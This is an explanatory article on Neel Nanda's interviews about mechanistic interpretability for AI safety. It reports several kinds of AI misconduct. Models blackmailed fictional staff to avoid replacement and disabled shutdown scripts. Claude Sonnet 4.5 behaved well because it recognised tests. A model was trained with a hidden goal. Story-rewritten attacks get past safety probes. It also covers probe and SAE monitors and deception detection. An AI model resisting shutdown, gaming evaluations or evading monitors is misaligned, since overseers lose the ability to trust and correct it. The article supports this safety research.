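# Neel Nanda's 80,000 Hours interviews on whether mechanistic interpretability can make AI safe

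## The two interviews and how Nanda changed his mind

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what a neural network does by examining its internal numbers as well as its outputs. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, about whether this research can help make advanced AI safe. Wiblin gives the recording dates as 17 and 21 July 2025. The podcast released the conversation in two parts. Episode 222, released on 8 September 2025, runs for about three hours and covers what interpretability tools have achieved, where they fall short, and what Nanda no longer expects of them. *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025), episode 223, followed on 15 September. It is shorter and mostly about careers, with some discussion of how safety researchers get things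 done inside a large AI company.

Nanda studied at Cambridge and then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, whose research on image models had drawn him into the field. He joined DeepMind in 2023 as an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he ended up running the team "by accident". He has also mentored about 50 junior researchers.

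### What researchers can see inside a network

Engineers train neural networks rather than designing them as they would a bridge or an ordinary program. They run a flexible, general-purpose structure on an example, adjust it slightly to bring its output closer to the one they want, and repeat this trillions of times. The result often works very well, even though nobody has specified how it should work.

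People therefore call networks black boxes, a label that Nanda accepts only in part. The parameters are billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next, and anyone who has the model can look at all of them. The activations are the lists of numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes a particular input, and a researcher can record all of these too. The arithmetic that links parameters and activations is simple, but nobody has a guide to what the numbers mean.

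Nanda's favourite comparison is with biology. Evolution favours whatever survives a little better. Like training, it produces great complexity through small steps, with no pressure to make the results easy for humans to understand. Biologists have few laws as tidy as those of physics, yet they have learned an enormous amount about organisms they don't fully understand. Nanda wants interpretability to be the biology of AI, studying the structures that training happens to produce.

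A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of ten thousand gives a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions, which follows the same rules. The most useful regularity so far is that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, a fixed pattern across the activations whose strength tracks how far the concept is present. This is more common than the arrangement early researchers hoped for, in which each number, or "neuron", would stand for one concept. In Nanda's toy version, up and down might mean happy and sad, while left and right mean noun and verb. Real directions can run diagonally, so someone who reads one number at a time misses the structure.

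A model may represent millions of concepts with only thousands of numbers, so the directions for those concepts can't all be at right angles to one another, and a strong signal along one shows up faintly along others. Nanda calls the link between concepts and directions "shockingly clean and useful", though he doubts that it holds universally. Two of the field's main tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, depend on this link.

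Researchers can change the numbers as well as read them, which allows experiments that no neuroscientist can do. Suppose someone wants to know where a language model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The experiment goes like this:

1. Ask the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and record the activations.
2. Ask the same question about Babe Ruth, the baseball player.
3. Partway through the second run, overwrite one chunk of the activations with the ones recorded for Jordan, and leave everything else alone.
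4. See whether the answer changes from baseball to basketball.

If it does, that chunk carried the fact. Researchers call this activation patching, and they can repeat it chunk by chunk to map where the model stores a piece of knowledge. They can't do this with a brain, because they can't run the same brain twice under identical conditions with only a few neurons altered.

Researchers can also study a model more simply, by varying its prompts and reading what it writes. Nanda thinks that interpretability researchers have neglected these black-box methods for historical reasons. The methods became much more informative once companies began training models to produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the final answer. A language model generates one word (strictly, one piece of a word) at a time, and each one becomes part of the next input. The computation for each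 word passes through perhaps 100 layers, which Nanda estimates is enough for only five or ten steps of useful reasoning. The model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate steps and continuing from them. Nanda compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The model needs it to solve a hard problem, so the text is part of the computation, much as the activations are, but nothing in the training ensures that the text describes that computation accurately.

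### Why full understanding looked possible

When Nanda entered the field around 2020, he had always heard that networks were inscrutable. Olah's work persuaded him otherwise. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a network as early microscopists had studied living tissue, spending thousands of hours, if necessary, tracing individual neurons and their connections. The paper made three claims, which it labelled speculative: the basic units of a network are meaningful features, which correspond to directions; parameters connect these features into circuits whose workings a person can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different models.

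Their best evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation. As the curve rotates away from that orientation, the neuron stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts. Nick Cammarata and colleagues pointed out in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that the training rewarded only correct categories, not curve detection, and that finding curves in natural photographs is a hard problem in its own right.

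The researchers' checks were unusually thorough. They generated images that made a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They drew artificial curves and confirmed that the neurons responded to the expected orientations. They also set parameters by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

If every neuron were meaningful in this way, Cammarata and colleagues argued, the path to completely reverse-engineering a network would be open. They knew that some were not. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, a researcher has 25 possible relationships to disentangle. (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, now blames most of that muddle on fixable flaws in the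 early network.)

One of the results that most encouraged Nanda was his own work on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a limit, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, to add numbers that wrap round at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right by memorising them, but failed on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it hadn't been trained on. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

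Nanda and his co-authors studied the network's parameters and activations and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. With a smaller limit of 7, for example, 5 + 4 should come to 2. Each step is one-seventh of a circle, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Together they make about 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. A full turn changes nothing, so the result is 102.9°, the angle for 2.

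The network represents each angle $x$ by two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For the sum above, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, as they should be. To read off the answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the candidate's own. The score peaks where the difference is zero:

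| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, each step is only about 3.2° wide, so the best wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The trained network avoids near-ties by doing the sum on five circles at once and adding up the scores. Counting up by one means turning through 14 of these steps on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five. Mathematicians call breaking a signal into regular waves like these Fourier analysis, which is why Nanda says the algorithm uses Fourier transforms.

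A neat explanation can fit a network's behaviour and still be false, so it has to be tested. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five key frequencies (the five circles), performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of just five cosines, which had a lower error on unseen pairs than the original scores.

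The analysis also explained the grokking. The circle method had been growing steadily while performance on unseen pairs was still poor, and the sudden jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that did the addition with pictures. This partly supports Olah's third claim, although modular addition is an unusually tidy task with one exact answer.

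Would anything learned from such small models hold for large ones? In February 2023 Daniel Filan put that question to Nanda on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Nanda said that he was confused about it, but he had one encouraging case. While he was at Anthropic, researchers there had found a simple circuit, the induction head, in two-layer models, where it helps to track connections across long stretches of text. They then found it in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. (GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 175 billion.)

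His ambitions in that interview were still high. He likened the work to recovering the source code of a compiled program, and he held himself to the "extremely high standard" of knowing which algorithms a system runs. But he said a method that needed two years of work to look for misalignment in a single system would be reasonably useful, and one that could give a fair idea within a day of whether a system was deceptive would be more useful.

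### What changed

According to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. He described the change to Wiblin as a move from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Around 2020, he thought it plausible that researchers could understand everything important inside a model. Even then he thought the attempt would probably fall short, but that the chance of getting very far made it worth making, and he still thinks it was. But he said it "just hasn't worked out very well", because models are too messy for anyone to give the robust guarantees that some people want from the field, such as that a model is not deceptive.

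He separates this from the broader project of using a model's internals to understand it, which he thinks has gone well and has already produced tools that help with safety. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and he now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal", though he attached no percentages to either. This revision doesn't imply that the field is worth less overall, since a small chance of a huge benefit and a good chance of a moderate one can have the same expected value. But it does affect which work to choose. Someone who hopes for complete understanding has reason to investigate every neuron, while someone who expects gaps will prefer methods that still help when much of the model remains unexplained.

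In his introduction to the episode, Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", which is blunter than anything Nanda said when discussing his change of view. Nanda interrupted that discussion to say he did not want listeners to conclude that "we should give up on the field" or massively cut investment in it. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other kinds of alignment research but still needs people.

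Nanda's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks.

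## What interpretability tools have done for safety

People who discuss AI safety often concentrate on how to make a model safe in the first place. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he expects interpretability to help more with what comes afterwards. A company has to test the finished model, monitor it once people are using it, and work out what went wrong when it does something alarming. In a test, a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, and its activations may reveal this when its answers don't. Monitoring has to be cheap, because a monitor as large as the model itself would double the cost of running it. And an alarming incident needs a diagnosis before anyone can say how worried to be. (When Nanda's team investigated models that had disabled a shutdown script, the explanation turned out to be confusion about the instructions.)

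Nanda compares this work to an x-ray, which helps a doctor decide how to treat a broken leg even though it can't mend the leg. Interpretability researchers can also change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. But companies already have many ways to change what a model does, such as rewriting its instructions or training it on new examples, and very few ways to find out what is happening inside it. If a monitor shows that someone is using a model to help make a bioweapon, the company could subtract the bioweapons direction and hope that this breaks something, but Nanda would prefer to turn the model off.

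### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. Statisticians would recognise it as ordinary regression, and it is older than mechanistic interpretability. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher would:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer.
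3. Find a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.
4. Choose a threshold, and flag any new prompt whose sum exceeds it.

Here is an invented case in which the layer has only two numbers:

| Prompt | Activations | Label | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | harmful | 1 |
| B | (4, 3) | harmful | 1 |
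| C | (1, 2) | harmless | −1 |
| D | (3, 4) | harmless | −1 |

No cut-off on either number alone separates the labels, but weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0 separate them perfectly. A new prompt with activations (5, 2) scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the probe flags it. In a real model, the sum has thousands of terms, and a standard fitting procedure finds the weights.

Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", and it was an experiment on a different technique that persuaded him. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on his team at DeepMind, published it in March 2025. They wanted a classifier that would recognise a harmful request even inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. Using Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, they trained the probe on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained one of four jailbreaks. They then tested it on 3,850 prompts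 from other datasets, with two jailbreaks not used in training. Because a probe might detect only harmful vocabulary, they also included harmless requests built around harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

On these unfamiliar prompts the probe scored 0.999. Wiblin described this to Nanda as detecting harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda said this was technically true, but people would probably be more impressed than they should be. The harmful intent was the user's, not the model's. Attackers had also had little chance to design jailbreaks against probes, as they surely will once companies rely on them.

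The figure is an AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It isn't a detection rate, because how many harmful prompts a probe catches, and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake, depends on the score threshold for flagging a prompt.

Even a real detection rate of 99.9% could leave most alarms false. If 1,000 of 10 million prompts are harmful, a probe that catches 99.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 999 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. A company that banned every flagged user would then ban about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

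False alarms matter less if the probe only selects prompts for further checking. Nanda imagines a second, more expensive monitor, perhaps a language model trained for the job, that reads only the 1% of traffic the probe ranks as most suspicious. For 10 million prompts, it would run 100,000 times, at about a hundredth of the cost of checking every prompt. But it would miss any harmful prompt outside that 1%.

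### Probes in commercial models

In the second episode, Nanda told 80,000 Hours what the people who decide whether a safety technique goes into a frontier model care about:

- **Effectiveness:** does it solve a problem that they care about?
- **Side effects:** does it make the model worse for ordinary users? Nanda said that papers often don't check how often a monitor fires on normal traffic.
- **Running cost:** how much does it add to the price of each answer?
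- **Implementation cost:** how much work is it to build in? Steering a model towards a "be ethical" direction needs very little computation, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many other teams share.

DeepMind has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems the team met in building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores, which works on short prompts. But if someone hides one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, the average barely changes. Using the peak of a moving average finds the request, but a prompt that long is also more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly. The team selected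 a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, peak of moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
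| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. This combination had a lower measured error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Worryingly, the last column shows that an attacker who rewrites a request as a story gets past the selected probe more than 40% of the time. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

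Anthropic's results against attackers look better, though its system guards against a different danger, mainly help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% overall. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier design, in which one large classifier read every exchange. Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that unlocked all eight of the forbidden questions.

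A probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for even a small separate language model. They also found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a text classifier than between those of two text classifiers. That supports another of Nanda's reasons for liking probes, which is that they work differently from monitors that read text, so the two can catch each other's mistakes.

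Both companies were looking for misuse by people, but researchers have also trained probes to detect sabotage by the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that these probes beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost and without access to the model's written reasoning. False alarms may still hinder real use. A probe of this kind can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs, so it won't reveal harm that the model doesn't represent as harm.

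Probes also need to be rechecked when the model changes. In the two-number example, suppose an update to the model adds 1.5 to every score. The harmful prompts now score 2.5 and the harmless ones 0.5. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC stays at 1, but every harmless prompt is now above the threshold of 0. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents real updates after which false-alarm rates shifted while the AUROC hardly changed. Developers can catch this by running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the probe after each update and counting the alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also warns that even a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 may be relying on a shortcut in the data rather than identifying malicious content.

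### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to discover a model's concepts without labels. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large learned list, often of around 100,000. Given the activations $x$, it produces a strength $f_i$ for each item, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the matching directions $d_i$:

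$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. Training then minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(f)$ measures how much of the list is in use, for instance by counting the active items, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this measure. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate each item and guesses what the item means.

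This formula has no term for meaning. Nanda's reasoning, as he explained it to 80,000 Hours, is that most concepts are irrelevant most of the time. A model that knows about a certain podcast rarely needs that knowledge, so a direction for the podcast should rarely be active, whereas an arbitrary direction mixes many concepts and is weakly active all the time. A computer can therefore optimise for sparsity as a proxy for meaning, and this often works. In a tiny one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found three directions for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One was specific to ordinary text converted into that form, which nobody would have thought to train a probe to detect.

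Sometimes, though, the sparsest description isn't the meaningful one. Let $e$ be the direction for "starts with E" and $a$ the direction for everything else the model represents about elephants. The word "elephant" then produces $e + a$. For simplicity, let "echo" produce only $e$.

| Items on the SAE's list | Active on "echo" | Active on "elephant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ and $a$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
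| $e$ and $(e + a)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both lists reconstruct both words perfectly, but training favours the second because it uses fewer items. Its first item now means "starts with E, but isn't elephant", so a researcher who used it to find words beginning with E would miss "elephant". This problem is called feature absorption. Nanda said that separate items for Einstein and Feynman can likewise each absorb "male scientist", and the SAE may end up with no separate item for that idea. He credits a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, with substantial progress on the problem.

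The March 2025 experiment tested whether such flaws matter in practice. The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Instead, Smith and colleagues found that the best single SAE item couldn't fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 items could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original $x$ scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

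The SAEs did help in one way, by showing the team that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which would have let a probe succeed by looking for question marks. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, reported that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. SAEs also require a lot of computing power. Nanda said that the set his team released for Gemma 2 took about as much as training GPT-3. The team cut back its work on SAEs.

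Sam Marks of Anthropic thought the experiment showed less than this about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced a classifier that coped better with new jailbreaks, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He also doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. On that view, the result counted against interpretability in general. The DeepMind researchers replied that they had based their conclusion on several failed applications, not just this one, and that SAEs ought to help with a task as important as detecting harmful intent. Marks is right that the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but that hardly matters to a company choosing a monitor, because the probe worked better and cost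 less.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Marks also led the experiment that Nanda cites as one of his favourite successes for interpretability. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and gave it to several teams, some with SAEs and some without, that competed to find the goal. By Nanda's account, most of the teams found it and a team with an SAE won. The winning team's one member in New York had finished before its members on the Pacific coast started work, so the others formed a separate team, which did less well.

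With so few teams, it's hard to separate the value of the tool from the skill of the person using it. Marks has since added that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also did well in the audit, so the SAE may not have been the only way to succeed. He concluded that ordinary methods could reveal more about a model's training data than he had realised. Nanda supervised an easier version of the audit, in which a model learned to give clues to a secret word without seeing the word. Several techniques recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, including SAEs and methods that used only prompts.

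Interpretability tools faced a test on a real product in September 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda's team, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The likely reason was evaluation awareness. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

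Anthropic's researchers looked for this recognition in the activations. Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they found SAE features related to evaluations that became more active as training went on. The researchers also derived directions from pairs of statements, one saying that a scenario was real and the other that it was fiction. When they steered against these directions and reran the tests, the model remarked much less often that it was in a test, and measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

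That figure doesn't apply to every test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* separates traps that tempt the model to misbehave from longer conversations with an automated auditor, and misbehaviour rose only in some cases. Even with its awareness of testing suppressed, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to test awareness, so 8% shouldn't be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The experiment did establish that the original 0% was too low. It also fits Nanda's preference for diagnosis, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour to learn about it, not to repair it.

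The SAE features helped show what was happening inside the model, but Nanda's team judged that they were no better for steering it than directions made from simple contrasting pairs. The jailbreak experiment had a similar result. When researchers know what they're looking for and can collect good examples of it, a probe or a contrasting pair takes fewer resources and is usually more accurate. If they don't know what to look for, an SAE can suggest possibilities they would never have thought to label, though they then have to check these by other means.

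Deception doesn't fit neatly into either case. People know roughly what they want to detect, but they may not be able to label it. Nanda worries that perhaps 30% of the examples in a deception dataset might actually show a model that was honest but confidently wrong. Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of it lies in situations like this one, where no available data isolates what people want to detect. For example, one model might report what it believes, while another reports what its human judges believe. Both give the same answers whenever the judges are right, so people can't use examples the judges labelled correctly to tell the two models apart.

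## Whether a model can be understood well enough to rule out deception

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model appears to cooperate while working against its operators. Such a model could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, so its answers are poor evidence. Faking its activations seems much harder, so many researchers, including Nanda for a time, concluded that interpretability could reliably catch such deception. He argued against that conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post he wrote in a personal capacity, and defended his argument to 80,000 Hours two months later.

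### Nanda's argument

His reasoning goes like this:

1. To guarantee from a model's internals that it isn't deceptive, researchers must understand so much of it that the rest is too small to contain deception.
2. The part they don't understand will stay large.
3. So interpretability can't provide the guarantee.

To illustrate the first premise, Wiblin said that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, which he thought optimistic, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may therefore have missed one, so Nanda is more hopeful about demonstrating misalignment than about ruling it out.

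The second premise is a forecast about systems far more intelligent than people, assuming research stays on its current course, and Nanda says he isn't very confident in it. He also guesses that models implement important capabilities, including deception, in their tidier parts rather than in the messy parts nobody can explain. If so, researchers could find deception without understanding the whole model. But they would be relying on that guess, so they couldn't guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

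Nanda also claims that no other method can provide a guarantee. He thinks people make an "isolated demand for rigor" when they see the flaws in black-box tests but assume interpretability has none as serious. He told 80,000 Hours that a guarantee about a neural network would be like a guarantee that a particular human will never betray you.

Testing a system from outside is difficult because there can be too many possible inputs to try. A system that takes 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If it misbehaves on just one, and the testers don't know which, they have to try that exact combination to find out. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples it takes to certify that a system has learned exactly the right function. Some functions are easy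 to certify, but even slightly more capacity than the task needs can make certification exponentially hard.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it. Developers could then act on that probability, but the center describes this as a problem worth working on, not a finished method. Nanda allows that AI systems short of superintelligence might find better methods, or serve as trusted monitors themselves.

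### What partial detection is worth

Nanda said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful. To see why, suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their new model is deceptive. They have a scan that wrongly raises the alarm on 5% of honest models. If it catches 80% of deceptive ones, the chance that a model is deceptive after a clear scan is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%$$

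The result depends heavily on how many deceptive models the scan catches:

| Share of deceptive models caught | Chance of deception after a clear scan |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 0.12% |

A clear result from the weakest scan means very little. The middle scan removes more than three-quarters of the risk, which is worthwhile, but the remaining 2.3% chance of deception is too high for a clear result to be a guarantee. A second test can lower the risk further if it catches models that the first one misses. If it catches half of those and has the same rate of false alarms, the chance of deception after two clear results is about 1.2%. If it misses exactly the same models as the scan, it adds nothing.

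This is why Nanda wants a portfolio of methods that fail in different ways. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that lie detection adds a layer of safety, but that deploying an untrusted model with no other protection still looks risky.

Nanda wrote his post partly in response to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Nanda originally thought he was refuting the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but he edited the post after a closer reading because Amodei hadn't explicitly claimed this.

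Amodei's stated goal is a "brain scan" that would be very likely to reveal many kinds of problem, including dishonesty. He said Anthropic's target for 2027 was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". The scan in the middle row of the table might meet that standard, so Amodei was not promising to rule deception out. He and Nanda differ more over how far the field can get. Amodei wrote of being "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" and said he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Nanda doubts that the methods will become highly reliable without a breakthrough.

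### Why so much remains unexplained

The calculation above assumes a figure for the share of deceptive models that the scan catches. Nobody knows the true share, because researchers lack confirmed cases to test the scan on. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, mistaken, or following rules of thumb without any view of the truth.

Even dramatic behaviour can be ambiguous. Anthropic found that its own and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail staff at a fictional company that planned to replace them. This looks like self-preservation, but Sen Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, found that a model still resorted to blackmail when he told it that it was a human, and that it recommended self-preservation when he told it that it was advising another AI. Nanda still considers the blackmail bad, but thinks it may be an accident of role-play rather than a sign of a hidden goal, which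 would call for a different remedy.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this ambiguity undermines existing attempts to evaluate deception detectors. Without examples that are fairly certain to be strategic deception, researchers can't easily check whether a detector would work on real cases.

Measurement error is a problem even when the concept is clear. Andy Arditi, working with Nanda, found that a model's tendency to refuse a request corresponds to a single direction. Researchers find only an approximation to such a direction. If their estimate is 10° off, their reading contains about 98% of the true refusal signal, plus 17% of whatever lies along the direction of the error. If that is an unrelated concept with a strength of 10, the reading will be 1.7 even when the model has no tendency to refuse. The estimate is accurate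 enough to predict most refusals, but not to show that a faint signal is absent.

A model also does many things at once. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact, but other influences feed into the answer too:

- The word "Jordan" makes "basketball" a little more likely on its own.
- Basketball is a common answer to questions about sport.
- Football may be more popular still, which pushes the other way.
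- The question is in English, so the answer should be too.

Full understanding would have to cover all of these for every answer. Nanda compares it to knowing a person so well that you could tell that he was talking 1% faster than usual because he had slept half an hour less.

Finally, researchers may not know what kind of algorithm to look for. Nanda did not know that his modular addition network used trigonometry until he examined it. Someone who expects a different algorithm can easily find evidence that seems to confirm it, which Nanda considers a common mistake in weaker interpretability papers.

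### How good researchers fooled themselves

Nanda's favourite cautionary example is ROME, a method from David Bau's group for editing facts in a language model. He thinks highly of the work. The researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to related questions, so when asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome. They seemed to have found where the model stored the fact and replaced it.

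Nanda explains the problem by comparing the model's early layers to a database. An editor could replace the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, or keep it and add ten new records for Rome that outweigh it. Either edit would make the model give directions to Rome.

Later researchers distinguished between the two explanations by mentioning the Eiffel Tower and then asking the edited model where Barack Obama was born. If the edit had changed only one record, the model should have answered correctly, but it answered "Rome". The edit had pushed "Rome" so strongly that it affected an unrelated answer. The original experiment showed that a model can work out the consequences of a changed fact, but not that the old fact was gone.

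This matters for "unlearning", which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda thinks the field should be called "knowledge suppression", because an attacker can break a mechanism that suppresses knowledge much more easily than recreate knowledge that has been deleted. Evidence from November 2026 supports him. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

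Nanda's other example is *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper he supervised on how tiny networks learn group composition. The network gets two operations and has to output the single operation with the same combined effect. Modular addition is one case, and shuffling cards is another. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

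Nanda started with a complicated hypothesis about the networks' algorithm, found evidence for it, and published. A second paper argued that he was partly right but had missed several important things. A third argued the same about both earlier papers and offered a more rigorous account that unified them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he thinks he believes the third paper, "but I'm not entirely sure". Explaining a tiny network on an exact mathematical task took three papers, so a neat account of deception in a frontier model deserves a good deal of suspicion.

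### The case for aiming at full understanding

According to Nanda, few of his more ambitious colleagues expect to reverse-engineer a model completely, but some reply that researchers will understand enough that the rest won't matter. Others agree with him that researchers won't understand that much, but still see trying as the best way to discover useful tools, since it has already produced sparse autoencoders.

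Another reply is that Nanda is judging too early, since a method that loses to probes today might match them in a year and far surpass them in two. He concedes that this could be true, but calls it "kind of an unfalsifiable position". He thinks a method that will be useful in two years should probably be doing something useful already. He also thinks that some colleagues, who always cared most about finding things nobody knew to look for, have reason to be much happier with the results so far.

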